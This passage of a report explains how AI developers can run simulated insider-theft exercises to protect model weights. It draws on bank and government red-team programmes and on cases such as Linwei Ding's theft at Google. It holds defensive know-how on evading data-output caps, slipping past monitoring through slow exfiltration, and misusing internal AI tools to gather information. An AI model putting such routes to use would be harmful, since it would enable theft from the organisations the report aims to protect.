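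To find out, a company could give a tester the account of a new engineer on an ordinary product team, along with the AI tools that engineers use. The tester would have a few days to answer questions about unrelated projects, such as how the company cleans its training data, and project leads would mark the answers. Repeating the test without the AI tools would show how much the company had been relying on confusion to keep its secrets. OpenAI could also use the test to check its reply to Reuters, because a tester with that account should find nothing from the separate, restricted repositories.

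Reuters' sources said that tighter controls could take up engineering time and slow the work, and the companies' relatively open research habits help them to recruit. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI's recent spending suggests that it now gives security somewhat more weight relative to speed. One source said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, apparently the same effort as the earlier sprint.

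### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with installing it. The device was wrapped in toilet paper behind a television. The charging document includes a surveillance camera image of a man looking behind the television on 5 October. The authorities identify him as the engineer.

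OpenAI reported finding the device, and prosecutors allege that the engineer put it there. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. He was allegedly in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. According to Yildirim, the FBI is exploring whether he was collecting information for the Saudi government.

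Some controls worked, since OpenAI found the device and had a camera in the room. An exercise could measure how reliably a company finds such devices. A tester with an ordinary engineer's badge could leave inert, clearly labelled boxes in several meeting rooms, and the company could count the days until somebody reported each one. If cleaners found most of the boxes and security staff found none, the company would learn that it relies mainly on cleaners to find such devices.

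The alleged searches raise a harder problem, because an internal AI tool can undermine permissions that looked adequate when staff had to search by hand. A travel plan might sit in one document, a guest list in another and a meeting request in a third, each open to many employees for a good reason. A tool that reads all three can piece together information that no single document contains. In an exercise, a tester would ask the tool for information that an engineer has no reason to want, such as an executive's movements. The company would check whether the tool answered, whether it logged the question and whether anyone reviewed the log. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes building real-time monitoring for the actions of the company's AI agents. Monitoring what employees ask an agent to do is a related but separate task, because an employee can misuse a tool that is working as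 designed.

A reporting drill could cover approaches like the alleged recruitment. It is normal for AI engineers to get job offers from abroad, so employees need to know which ones to report to the security team. A staged offer would show whether they know this, but it would reveal little about how someone would respond if the job and the money were real.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor

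Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations in April 2026, under its Project Glasswing programme. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws. According to Fortune (2026), Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached the model on the day the programme began, through access Anthropic had given a third-party contractor.

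The reports concern use of the model, not theft of its weights. One commentator told Fortune that if members of an online forum could get in, China already had, but the commentator was guessing from how easy access looked. A security specialist quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) blamed the combination of the contractor's access and a predictable web address, calling it the weakest link in the controlled release.

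The control that failed was the limit on what the contractor could access. Before launch, Anthropic could have given a tester the same contractor account and asked them to reach any model outside the contract. The tester would need access to the final setup, even if only for a day, because companies often create new addresses, accounts and permissions just before a release. A test from the previous month would have examined a different system.

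Information about Mythos Preview had already leaked in March through a misconfigured content management system, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. Both were careless mistakes. Simulated insider exercises are an expensive way to look for such errors, and automated checks of what the company has made public would probably find them sooner.

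### The Linwei Ding case at Google

The clearest case of insider theft at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips, systems and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. Prosecutors showed that he had secretly been working with technology companies in China, including one he founded.

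According to the indictment, Ding began uploading files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Google did not question him until December 2023, after it detected further uploads. It later searched his network activity history and found the earlier uploads. Google's systems had therefore recorded the theft well enough to help reconstruct what he took, but nobody had detected it from those records at the time.

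A three-week exercise might have missed this weakness. Alarms often respond to sudden changes, and a tester in a hurry creates a bigger change than someone who copies files for a year. In a better exercise, a long-serving employee would, with permission, move marked dummy documents to an outside account a few at a time over several months. Google could also run its logs from 2022, which record a real theft, through its current detection software without telling the analysts which employee to look for. That would be cheap and would show whether the company would now notice the theft within days or still need more than a year.

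## How is a test with employee-level access run?

To run a test with employee-level access, a company decides what it wants to learn, gives a tester the accounts an employee in a particular role would have, and compares what the tester did with what the security team noticed. Most of the work happens before the tester starts using the accounts and after the tester finishes.

The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework is a detailed public procedure for covertly testing banks. Preparation takes up to six months, testing takes at least twelve weeks, and the reports and repair plan take roughly another eighteen weeks (ECB, 2025). The testers normally start outside the bank. If a control holds them up for too long, the bank can give them a "leg-up" past it, such as an account on its internal network. A test with employee-level access starts with a leg-up, and most of the remaining procedure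 still applies.

### The question and the role

The company should be able to write its question in one sentence and say before the test what would count as failure. For the hypothetical developer with the dummy weights, the question might be whether a researcher in their first month could copy the weights out of the company, and whether anyone would notice within a day. If the question is vaguer, such as how good the company's insider security is, everyone can find something reassuring in the results.

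The question determines which role the tester imitates:

- A new researcher has few contacts and whatever permissions the company hands out by default, so this role is good for finding defaults that are too generous.
- An infrastructure engineer maintains the servers and may have administrator rights. Here the company learns whether it can restrain, or at least notice, someone who could switch off a log.
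- A contractor should reach only what the contract covers, and should lose that access on the day the contract ends.
- A departing employee has a long history and a short time left. This role mainly tests whether the personnel department tells the security team about a resignation, and whether anyone then looks more closely at the account.

A good result for the new researcher is very weak evidence that the company could stop the engineer, who could do far more damage. A company may still be tempted to test the researcher first and stop there, because that role is the easiest to stage.

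### Who plays the insider

The company can invent an employee, bring in an outside tester whom staff know to be a tester, or ask a real employee to cooperate.

| Tester | Realism | Cost | Risk to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented employee | Colleagues treat the tester as a real newcomer, but monitoring software has no past behaviour to compare | High: personnel records, a cover job and time to settle in | Moderate: exposure, resentment from colleagues, a confrontation with guards |
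| Known outside tester | Good for permissions and technical limits; colleagues' reactions mean little | Usually the lowest, mainly the tester's fee | Low |
| Cooperating employee | Real permissions, habits and contacts | Weeks of the employee's normal work | Highest: suspicion from colleagues, or a warning left on their record |

A company can sensibly start with the known outside tester, who can find badly set permissions without deceiving anyone. Once the company has fixed those, a cooperating employee can test whether the monitoring works. The invented employee is worth the expense when the company wants to test its hiring process, or how colleagues treat a newcomer who asks odd questions.

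The company should add a fictitious employee through its normal onboarding process. The personnel department enters a new hire with a start date and a manager, and the IT department issues a laptop from stock and sets up accounts as it would for anyone else. If an administrator sets up the account by hand instead, they may guess wrong about which permissions a real researcher has, and the test would then not show what a real researcher could access.

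A cooperating employee needs protection that an outsider doesn't. Before the test, a senior executive should sign a statement that the employee is acting on instructions, and somebody outside the monitoring team should keep it. Afterwards, the company should remove any warnings that the exercise left on the employee's record. A detailed log also protects the employee if an investigator later wonders whether the employee used the exercise to take something real.

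### The trusted agents

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) calls the trusted agents the control team and says the team should be as small as possible. A leader with direct access to senior management runs the test day to day, a senior executive settles disputes, and a few specialists supply knowledge of the business and its systems. Members sign secrecy agreements, partly because it is hard to do their ordinary jobs for months without arousing suspicion.

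At an AI developer, five people might be enough: a leader from outside the monitoring team, an executive, a lawyer, someone in personnel who can create the employee record, and an engineer who runs the servers that hold the model weights.

The leader of a full bank test spends roughly 410 to 950 hours on it over about sixty weeks, and each other team member spends 250 to 530, based on the ECB's estimates of weekly hours. A three-week exercise with one role should take much less time, although preparation time will not fall in proportion.

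At banks, a test manager from the financial authority approves the choice of trusted agents and the test plan, and monitors the test. An AI developer would have to arrange this safeguard for itself. Without it, a company that tests itself could pick an easy role, allow too little time and announce a pass. The company could guard against this by having an outside assessor approve the question, the role and the schedule before the tester starts.

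Trusted agents are also insiders, so one of them could steal something during the exercise and blame the tester if an alarm went off. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), testers give the control team details of the internet domains, email accounts and files they plan to use, as far as they know them in advance, so that it can tell the test from a real attack. At least two trusted agents should check each alarm against this list, so that no single agent can dismiss a real theft as part of the test.

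### Rules of engagement and stop conditions

The rules of engagement state which targets the tester may pursue, which methods are allowed, how far the tester may deceive staff, and how the test will protect staff privacy. The ECB wants contracts to forbid testers from threatening, bribing or blackmailing employees, destroying equipment without permission, or attacking systems outside the agreed scope. Testers usually carry a signed letter of authorisation in case a guard or the police stop them.

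An insider exercise needs further rules because the tester works among colleagues. For example, the rules should cover whether the tester may read company-wide chat channels that contain personal conversations and, if the tester can propose code changes, who makes sure that nobody accepts a harmful one.

The rules should also cover the test's timing. The ECB gives the example of a test that coincides with a bank's quarterly financial statements. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a large training run or a model launch. However, a company that never tests during a launch will miss the last-minute changes to permissions.

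Developers may have less practice at this than their experience of red-teaming suggests. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about red-teaming AI systems, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and owners agree on terms. Researchers may complete this stage without reporting it. Even so, a team used to red-teaming chatbots shouldn't assume that it knows how to run a covert test on colleagues.

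Stop conditions specify when the trusted agents must pause or end the test. Deciding when to step in is difficult because the company wants to see how its defenders react. The ECB advises letting the reaction run unless it would harm the business or involve outsiders, for example if defenders shut down critical servers, report the incident to the bank's supervisor, or file a police report. In those cases, the leader should pause the test and reveal as little as possible so that it can continue.

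An AI developer should add at least two conditions for stopping the test: the tester reaches real weights or users' private data, or the company is about to question or discipline an innocent employee over something the tester did. The test should also pause if anyone finds signs of a real intruder, so that the defenders don't confuse the intruder with the tester.

### The dummy asset

The company should store the dummy weights in the same kind of place as the real ones, with the same permissions and alarms. If the dummy is easier to reach, the test will make the company's security look worse than it is. Monitoring rules that match particular file names or fingerprints need to cover the dummy too. Otherwise, an alarm that would detect theft of the real weights may miss the dummy.

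Opening the dummy weights file should not by itself raise an alarm, as opening a decoy asset would, because a researcher may have good reason to open real weights. The tester sends any copy to storage that the company controls, and the file contains a hidden mark so the company can find and delete every copy afterwards.

For algorithmic insights, a set of questions about unrelated projects can replace the dummy, but the tester then learns real secrets, which creates another problem.

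### Keeping the test from exposing real secrets

A tester with a realistic new researcher's account can read real chat messages, code and research notes. The test therefore adds one more person who could leak them, and perhaps a laptop of evidence that would be valuable to a thief. An outside tester may also go on to work for a competitor.

The most detailed advice on limiting outsiders' access to advanced AI comes from a related field, outside evaluators' tests of what models can do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its suggested controls include vetting evaluators, recording their sessions, requiring hardware security keys, and having them work in environments from which they can't export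 data. It also recommends credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for confirming that all access has ended.

Most of these controls suit an insider exercise, but a ban on exporting data would block what the tester is trying to do. The company can instead let the tester export only the dummy. If the tester comes across a real secret, they stop reading, note where it was and tell the trusted agents, without copying it as proof. Session recordings should go to the trusted agents and not to the monitoring team, which would otherwise have better information about the tester than about any real employee.

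Hurel and colleagues also warn about access that outlasts its purpose. An invented employee's account is especially risky, because an attacker could misuse it without any real person noticing. On the last day, a trusted agent should close every account, collect the badge and devices, and check that the old credentials no longer work. Under the ECB's guidance, testers also delete the organisation's sensitive material from their machines once they have delivered the final reports.

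The test report should be kept secret, since it describes a route to the company's most valuable files. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, describes an unnamed engineer who expected to be laid off and planted malicious code. DTEX says the engineer obtained a penetration-test report by deceiving someone and took the necessary credentials from it. The case is anonymous and comes from a vendor, but the precautions take little effort. A company should change every password that the testers found and keep passwords out of the report.

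### Running the test and granting help

The tester now starts work, logs every action and when it happened, and meets the trusted agents regularly. The ECB requires at least weekly meetings and recommends daily ones.

If after a week the tester still can't open the folder that holds the dummy, the company can record that the permissions held, then grant access to the folder and see whether the limit on outgoing data holds too. The company learns more this way than by ending the test there, because it can test each of RAND's independent security layers separately, even when the outermost one works.

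But each leg-up makes the result harder to interpret. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a field guide from the security firm mnemonic, recommends giving as little help as possible and documenting it rigorously. The ECB wants testers to agree beforehand on what help they may need, who will grant it and by what date, so that a stuck tester doesn't waste a month. The final report should separate what the tester achieved after receiving help from what they achieved alone.

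### The defenders' log and the measures

The tester's log records what the tester did, but not what the defenders noticed. The ECB has the defenders write their own report, which lists their detections and the matching log entries beside each of the testers' steps. Defenders can easily find a suspicious entry once they know when it occurred. Before revealing the test, the trusted agents should therefore save copies of the alarms, case notes and messages sent to the security team, so that reviewers can distinguish what people noticed during the test from what they found in the logs afterwards.

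From the two records, the company can work out five measures.

The company measures how far the tester got against milestones it set in advance, such as finding the dummy, opening it, copying it to a laptop and getting it out of the company.

The test report should identify the control that stopped the tester and whether it worked as designed. If the tester ran out of time, no control stopped them.

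**Time to detection** runs from the first action that ought to look suspicious until a person recognises it as a possible theft. An alarm that nobody has read does not count as detection.

**Time to response.** This runs from recognition to the moment when someone takes a step that prevents further loss, such as locking the account.

**Reports from colleagues.** The company counts how many people saw something odd and how many of them told the security team. Without the first number, two reports could mean that everyone who noticed something reported it, or that forty other people noticed and said nothing.

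In a hypothetical case, the tester starts copying the dummy at 14:00 on Tuesday and finishes at 22:00. Software raises an alarm at 14:10. An analyst reads it at 09:40 on Wednesday and locks the account at 11:10. Time to detection is 19 hours and 40 minutes, and time to response is an hour and a half. These times are useful only when compared with the eight hours that the theft took. In this case the company would have lost its model, even though the alarm was raised within ten minutes, because nobody was reading alarms in the evening.

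### Debrief, repair and retest

After the test, the trusted agents tell the defenders what happened. When and how they do this matters a good deal for trust, particularly if colleagues had befriended an invented employee. In the ECB's procedure, the testers deliver their report within four weeks and the defenders within ten. The two teams then replay the attack step by step and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. They can follow this with a joint exercise to try attacks that the original test had no time for. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) calls this purple teaming because it combines the red team of attackers and the blue team of defenders.

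The company then writes a repair plan. For each weakness, the ECB asks for the root cause, the proposed fix, who is responsible, when they expect to finish, and the risk of doing nothing. In the hypothetical case, the company needs somebody on duty at night, or software that can pause a large transfer until morning, rather than a new alarm.

The retest should repeat the original attempt and then vary it, because a rule written to match only what the last tester did will catch the repeat and miss the variation. The ECB describes its tests as snapshots, and access permissions at an AI developer can change within weeks, so a pass may not hold for long after the test date.

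### A worked example: testing an output limit

A tester should pay particular attention to the limit on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. For SL3, RAND suggests that staff could run their own code on the weights if the total output stayed below, for example, 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. As an illustration, it suggests that a server might release no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, or that each approved researcher might get a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts.

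At 400 kilobytes an hour, about 3.5 gigabytes can leave in a year, which is 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model. Fifty accounts with quotas of 1 gigabyte a month could together take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of the model.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte either. Models often still work reasonably well when each weight is stored in 4 bits, which would shrink a terabyte of 16-bit weights to 250 gigabytes. RAND advises companies to account for this when setting their limits.

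| Limit in force | Output in a year | Time to take out 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour for the whole server | 3.5 GB | 71 years |
| 1% of the model a year, all users together | 10 GB | 25 years |
| 1 GB a month, one account | 12 GB | Almost 21 years |
| 1 GB a month, 50 accounts together | 600 GB | 5 months |

If a tester with one account tries to extract more than 1 gigabyte in a month, the system will stop them. From this the company could reasonably conclude that theft would take two decades, although 50 colluding accounts would need only five months, or less if part of the model is enough. RAND suggests treating the weights as no more than a tenth of their actual size, which for this model means 100 gigabytes, an amount the 50 accounts could extract in two months.

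One administrator who could use many accounts, or an outsider who has stolen a batch of credentials, is a more plausible threat than a conspiracy of fifty researchers. The exercise must therefore test the combined limit across accounts as well as the limit on a single account.

The combined limit may also be too restrictive to keep in force. If all 50 researchers used their quotas at an even pace, they would reach the 1 per cent limit in six days. Their legitimate work would then stop for the rest of the year, and somebody would probably ask the security team to raise the limit or switch it off.

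The company can test the combined output limit with four test accounts instead of 50 testers. On a separate copy of the system that holds only dummy weights, it can set the combined limit to 2 gigabytes and give each account a limit of 1 gigabyte. If the accounts together get more than 2 gigabytes out, the combined limit has failed. The company should then confirm that the real system uses the same software and settings, and that its monitoring adds up output across accounts.

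### What a pass proves

A company that stages ten thefts and catches all ten still can't conclude that it would catch every thief, because one that sometimes misses thefts could also catch ten in a row by luck.

Let m be the miss rate, the share of such attempts that would get past the company's controls. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which the company would catch all n only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − m)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

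If a company catches all ten attempted thefts in a test, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is 26 per cent. A company that misses about a quarter of thefts would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching ten in a row. The bound falls to 9.5 per cent after 30 attempts and 5 per cent after 59. For a single attempt it is 95 per cent, so catching one theft is almost no evidence about the miss rate. A failed test is much more informative, because one successful theft proves that a route exists.

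The calculation overstates how much most real test programmes show, because repeated attempts are rarely independent. The same tester tends to use the same methods. The same alarm rule may catch every attempt, and the same alert analyst may be on duty each time. Once defenders have caught one tester, they watch more carefully for the next. If the company makes repairs between attempts, later attempts test a different system.

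If thirty attempts consist of three methods used ten times each, and repeating a method always gives the same result, the company has effectively made only three independent attempts. The bound is then 63 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent. The company would learn more from fewer repeats and a wider mix of testers, roles, methods and times of day. Even a varied programme measures only the average over the attempts its designers thought of, while a real insider can choose the route that looks least guarded.

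## What have tests from inside the network found at agencies, banks and technology companies?

Testers who start inside a network, or break into one, usually reach their targets, and the defenders often don't notice. At the US Department of the Interior, testers with an ordinary account tried more than 100 times to move fake personal data out of a cloud system, and the department neither blocked nor detected any of the attempts. At another federal organisation, testers went unnoticed for five months. A water utility isolated the first three compromised computers within 20 minutes but struggled once the testers had access from inside.

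These cases show how defences fail, but not how often. Organisations volunteer for many of the tests, and few of the results become public.

### The Interior Department's cloud test

The published test most like the exercise with dummy weights lasted a week and appears in *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024), a report by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DOI OIG). The office chose a cloud system that held sensitive personal data on tens of thousands of federal employees. The department supplied a copy with the same data and security controls so the test would not disrupt anyone's work.

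The testers used an account without special privileges on a computer inside the copied system and installed no extra software. They generated fake personal records that would look valid to the department's security tools, then tried to send them out in batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000.

The department relied on data loss prevention software, which is supposed to inspect outgoing traffic, block sensitive records and alert an analyst. The software stopped none of the attempts, and the testers took out more than a gigabyte of data, or over 30 million fake records. They watched the department's security logs and incident tracker throughout and saw no response. The department was free to cut off their computer, which would have ended the test. Nobody noticed even the final attempt, which the testers made without concealment to trigger a response.

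The hundred misses probably had a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than a hundred independent failures would be. The inspector general's first recommendation was to add rules for recognising sensitive data in outgoing traffic. Without such rules, the software would probably have missed further attempts too. The department had also never run the required regular tests of these controls since the system moved to the cloud, and one such test might have exposed the problem.

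The block on known malicious addresses did work. The testers simulated an infected computer that tried dozens of times to contact servers known to belong to attackers, and every attempt failed. However, such a block does little against an employee who uploads files to a personal cloud account, as Linwei Ding did at Google.

The department agreed with nine of the ten recommendations and partly agreed with the tenth, about unapproved cloud services. It promised stronger rules for outgoing data by December 2024. The inspector general said it would treat that recommendation as implemented only after its own retest had gone well. It had closed its recommendations from a 2015 review based on information it received at the time, but later found that some of the problems remained.

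The Interior Department may not be unusual. In *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2024), the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) also called for stricter rules to help prevent deliberate data theft.

This problem is harder for AI developers. Software can search for recognisable patterns in personal records, such as social security numbers, but a paragraph explaining a new training method has no standard format. The amount of data a thief would need also depends on the target. A gigabyte is only 0.1 per cent of a one-terabyte model, but it is far more than a thief would need for a complete training pipeline.

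### Five months unnoticed at a federal organisation

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a red team that tests government bodies and other organisations. In its SILENTSHIELD assessments, the team first attacks a federal organisation without notice, as a foreign state would, and then helps the defenders improve. In 2024, CISA published the results of one such assessment, which lasted about eight months in 2023 at a large organisation that CISA did not name.

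The testers started outside the network and got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, a phishing message. They then took control of the organisation's main network, reached its most sensitive servers and crossed into a partner organisation's network. After five months, CISA told the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, about the intrusion. The centre did not appear to be investigating, so the dwell time, meaning how long an intruder goes undetected, might have been much longer if CISA had not told it.

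The organisation missed several chances to detect the testers. Its security software caught several of their tools, including the one delivered by the phishing message, but the defenders did not always read the alerts as part of their daily routine. A fault in another tool caused 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, which the organisation's monitoring did not flag as unusual. System administrators did spot some odd activity and investigated it for weeks, but the security operations centre did not know about their investigation. The testers could see the administrators at work and moved elsewhere.

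Much of what the testers found would also have been useful to a dishonest employee. They used a phished employee's computer to search a shared drive, where they found a file of passwords that a former colleague had left. Two of the powerful accounts they used had passwords that nobody had changed for more than eight years. The most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection.

The organisation also kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, which would be far too short to reconstruct a theft as slow as Ding's. An AI developer that wants to catch slow theft needs to keep file access records for years, and an exercise can check whether investigators can search the old ones.

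The defenders had become used to catching their in-house red team, which relied on particular methods, and CISA's new methods got past nearly all of their detection rules. If a company always uses the same testers, its detection rate could therefore rise from one exercise to the next merely because its defenders are learning the testers' habits.

In the remaining three months, CISA met the defenders weekly. It withheld details such as which computers it had used, so they would have to find the traces themselves. Their response times improved, and they uncovered methods they had missed. The organisation removed more than 30 per cent of its service accounts (accounts used by software instead of people), rebuilt groups of servers from scratch and introduced a process to stop servers from making unusual outside connections.

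### The same attack on two organisations

In August 2026, CISA published a comparison of two tests it had run at the same time with similar methods, one on a provider of government services and the other on a water utility. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that both organisations had asked to be tested.

At the government organisation, the testers reached every sensitive system they targeted, as well as the organisation's cloud services, without being noticed. Their activity set off low- and medium-severity alerts, but these were mixed in with thousands of false alarms, some rated as more serious. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that staff eventually examined some of the genuine alerts, but marked them as false because they couldn't work out who owned the system involved or what it was for.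 The organisation had several security teams with different tools and no shared view, and its analysts had no written procedure for passing on a doubtful case. The testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

The water utility's defenders isolated the first three compromised computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) credits knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly, rather than a bigger budget. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, has an interest in encouraging its members, but CISA also stressed clear authority and well-filtered alerts.

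The exercise then became an assumed-breach test, in which the utility's trusted agents gave CISA a computer with the access CISA would have had if nobody had caught it. The testers took full control of the network and gained access to every employee's email in the cloud. The defenders flagged some of the cloud activity, but only after the testers were in. The defenders also stopped the testers at a machine that led towards the systems controlling the water equipment.

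The utility's performance against outsiders was therefore a poor guide to its performance against insiders. A dishonest employee doesn't need to send a phishing message, so an alarm that detects phishing can't catch them. If CISA had stopped after the 20-minute response, the utility would have had an excellent result but wouldn't have learned how much somebody with an ordinary computer could reach.

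Neither organisation had a process for cancelling stolen access tokens, which keep a user or program logged in. A company can easily miss this in an exercise if it checks only whether a departing employee's password still works. The tester should also check whether any sessions and connected applications that were already open still work.

### A control that held and access that someone forgot

One of CISA's older reports describes a barrier that clearly worked. In 2022 the team tested a large infrastructure organisation with several sites and what CISA (2023) called a "mature cyber posture". The testers moved between sites and got close to its sensitive business systems. At one of these systems, a request for a second proof of identity stopped them. They had a workable plan for reaching another, but CISA says they ran out of time, so there is evidence of an effective defence only at the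 first.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes another test, in which phishing failed but the team got in through access left over from an earlier security assessment. The team told the trusted agents about the leftover access immediately, then continued until it controlled the network and several sensitive systems. An AI developer that runs frequent exercises could create the same weakness, particularly if each team of testers assumes that somebody else closed the previous team's accounts.

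### How supervised bank testing works

Banks have the most established testing programmes, which regulators supervise. In the UK, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority run CBEST, in which testers attack a financial firm's live systems. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a test takes place when a regulator requests one as part of normal supervision, when the firm asks for one, or when the regulator wants to check repairs after an incident.

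Threat intelligence specialists first work out who might plausibly attack the firm and how. The testers then imitate those attackers, while a small control group inside the firm manages the test. This should stop a firm from choosing only the attacks it expects to survive.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo threat-led penetration testing, the sector's version of such a test, at least every three years. The ECB's TIBER-EU framework provides a procedure for these tests. Large banks that the ECB supervises directly must use outside testers. AI developers have no comparable duty and can postpone an inconvenient test indefinitely.

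These programmes regularly simulate insiders. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) lists insiders, states and organised criminals as the three main types of attacker that testers simulated. The regulators value insider scenarios because they test controls within the network instead of at its edge. Some scenarios combine attackers, for example by having criminals blackmail a member of staff. To simulate this without threatening anyone, testers can start with the access that the blackmailed employee would have. Under TIBER-EU, that access can be one of the leg-ups that testers and the bank agree in advance.

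### What the UK tests keep finding

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments of banks and other financial firms. Malicious insiders were again among the attackers that testers simulated most often. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. A tactic can be any step in an attack, such as collecting staff names from public websites, so not every successful tactic was a theft.

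Many of the weaknesses were basic. Users kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Some firms gave administrators and service accounts more access than they needed, or did too little to separate their software development systems from those that run the business. Some monitoring was poorly tuned, and some firms had trouble detecting data leaving their networks. Help desks with weak identity checks gave attackers another way in.

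The 2023 findings also included excessive permissions, missing logs and passwords stored in easily accessible internal repositories. In the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024), which marked the programme's tenth anniversary, the regulators were still stressing basic security and detection. This suggests that well-funded organisations with demanding regulators still find these problems hard to eliminate. It doesn't show that the tests fail to improve the firms that take them, because different firms may take part each year.

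In 2023, the regulators praised staff who promptly reported simulated phishing, specialists who removed attackers before they could disrupt important services, and firms that kept critical systems separate from the rest of the network.

The regulators combine their findings for all types of attacker, so readers can't tell whether simulated insiders got further than simulated criminals or how quickly firms caught them. AI developers could learn more from even a short anonymous table listing each insider scenario's starting role, furthest point reached and time to detection.

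### What technology companies publish

The best-known exercises that technology companies have published started from outside the network. In 2020 GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, sent 50 of its employees a fake message about a laptop upgrade, and 10 of them entered their passwords. The exercise showed that an outsider could get an employee's level of access, but it did not show what the outsider could do with it.

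Google's red team went further in an exercise described in the company's 2022 video series *Hacking Google*. The team sent employees gadgets that gave it control of their computers, then used that access to reach confidential designs for Google Glass, the company's computerised glasses. Google described the exercise partly to promote its security work, and a film is less useful as evidence than a report that lists times and missed alerts. Still, the exercise supports the concern that a thief with one employee's access can reach an unreleased product. Four years after the series, Hacktron got from an OpenAI employee's account to the company's main code repository. That case is more directly relevant to AI developers because the route went through a coding agent.

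### Which failures carry over to AI developers

Unread alerts are a problem for any company, and fixing that problem need not restrict researchers, but the cases above need different fixes. The Interior Department's software raised no alerts about the stolen data, so it needed better rules. The organisation in the SILENTSHIELD test had useful alerts but didn't read them reliably. At the government organisation in the 2026 comparison, staff read some genuine alerts but didn't know enough about the system to judge them. A company that responds to all three problems by buying more monitoring software could make the last two worse.

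The last problem seems especially likely at an AI developer, where researchers start and abandon experiments all the time. The company could test for it cheaply by raising a harmless alert on a research server and timing how long an analyst takes to find out who is using the server and why, since a thief would have that long to act.

Exposed and reused passwords are a problem at AI developers too. Code, notebooks and chat messages are convenient places to leave them, and a coding agent can search all three much faster than a person can. Developers can replace these passwords with short-lived ones without taking away access that researchers need, so this is a good problem to fix first.

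Excess permissions are harder to deal with at AI developers because researchers need broad access. A bank can usually explain why a branch employee shouldn't read its trading software, but an AI researcher may have a good reason to look at almost any project's code. Separating development from live systems, as is usually advised, also protects an AI developer less, because its most valuable models may be in the research environment for months before customers can use them.

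A developer could start by removing access that nobody uses. If no one in a given role has opened a folder in six months, removing that role's access will probably disrupt little work. A tester with that role can then try to reach the folder by other routes, such as a shared computing job or an internal AI tool. For material that researchers use every day, the company has to accept more risk of theft and put more effort into detecting it.

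Limits on outgoing data involve a similar conflict. The 8 gigabytes that went unflagged in the SILENTSHIELD test would take more than two years to leave a weight server under RAND's illustrative cap of 400 kilobytes an hour. A cap that strict may work for a weight server, but on an ordinary research cluster 8 gigabytes might be one small dataset, and an alarm set at that level would go off all day.

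AI developers may therefore find it difficult to copy the water utility's advantage, which was that its defenders knew what normal activity looked like. A researcher's normal activity can change completely with each new project. An AI developer would probably do better to define normal activity for particular assets, such as which programs ever read the weights, than for each researcher.

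## What have covert tests found at nuclear sites, airports and government buildings?

Guards at US federal buildings missed the prohibited item in about half of recent covert tests. Testers have also found weaknesses in the controls on access to secured areas of airports, though the government keeps the numbers secret. Most of these testers played outsiders, so the results are better evidence about guards and doors than about controls on employees.

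There is detailed guidance on protecting nuclear sites from insiders, but little public information on how often the controls work. The best-documented problem is that test details leak beforehand. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, for example, two guards saw the scenarios for an exercise the day before they took part in it.

### Insiders as part of the threat

A nuclear site designs its security around a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers it must be able to stop. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) advises states to include any credible insider threats in this description or in a national threat assessment. The guidance is not binding, but a site in a state that follows it has to plan for insiders as well as outsiders, whereas an AI developer aiming for RAND's SL2 can plan for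 outsiders alone.

The IAEA lists three advantages that insiders have over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. An insider may need only one of them. For example, a manager at headquarters with little physical access to the site could still issue a false delivery order.

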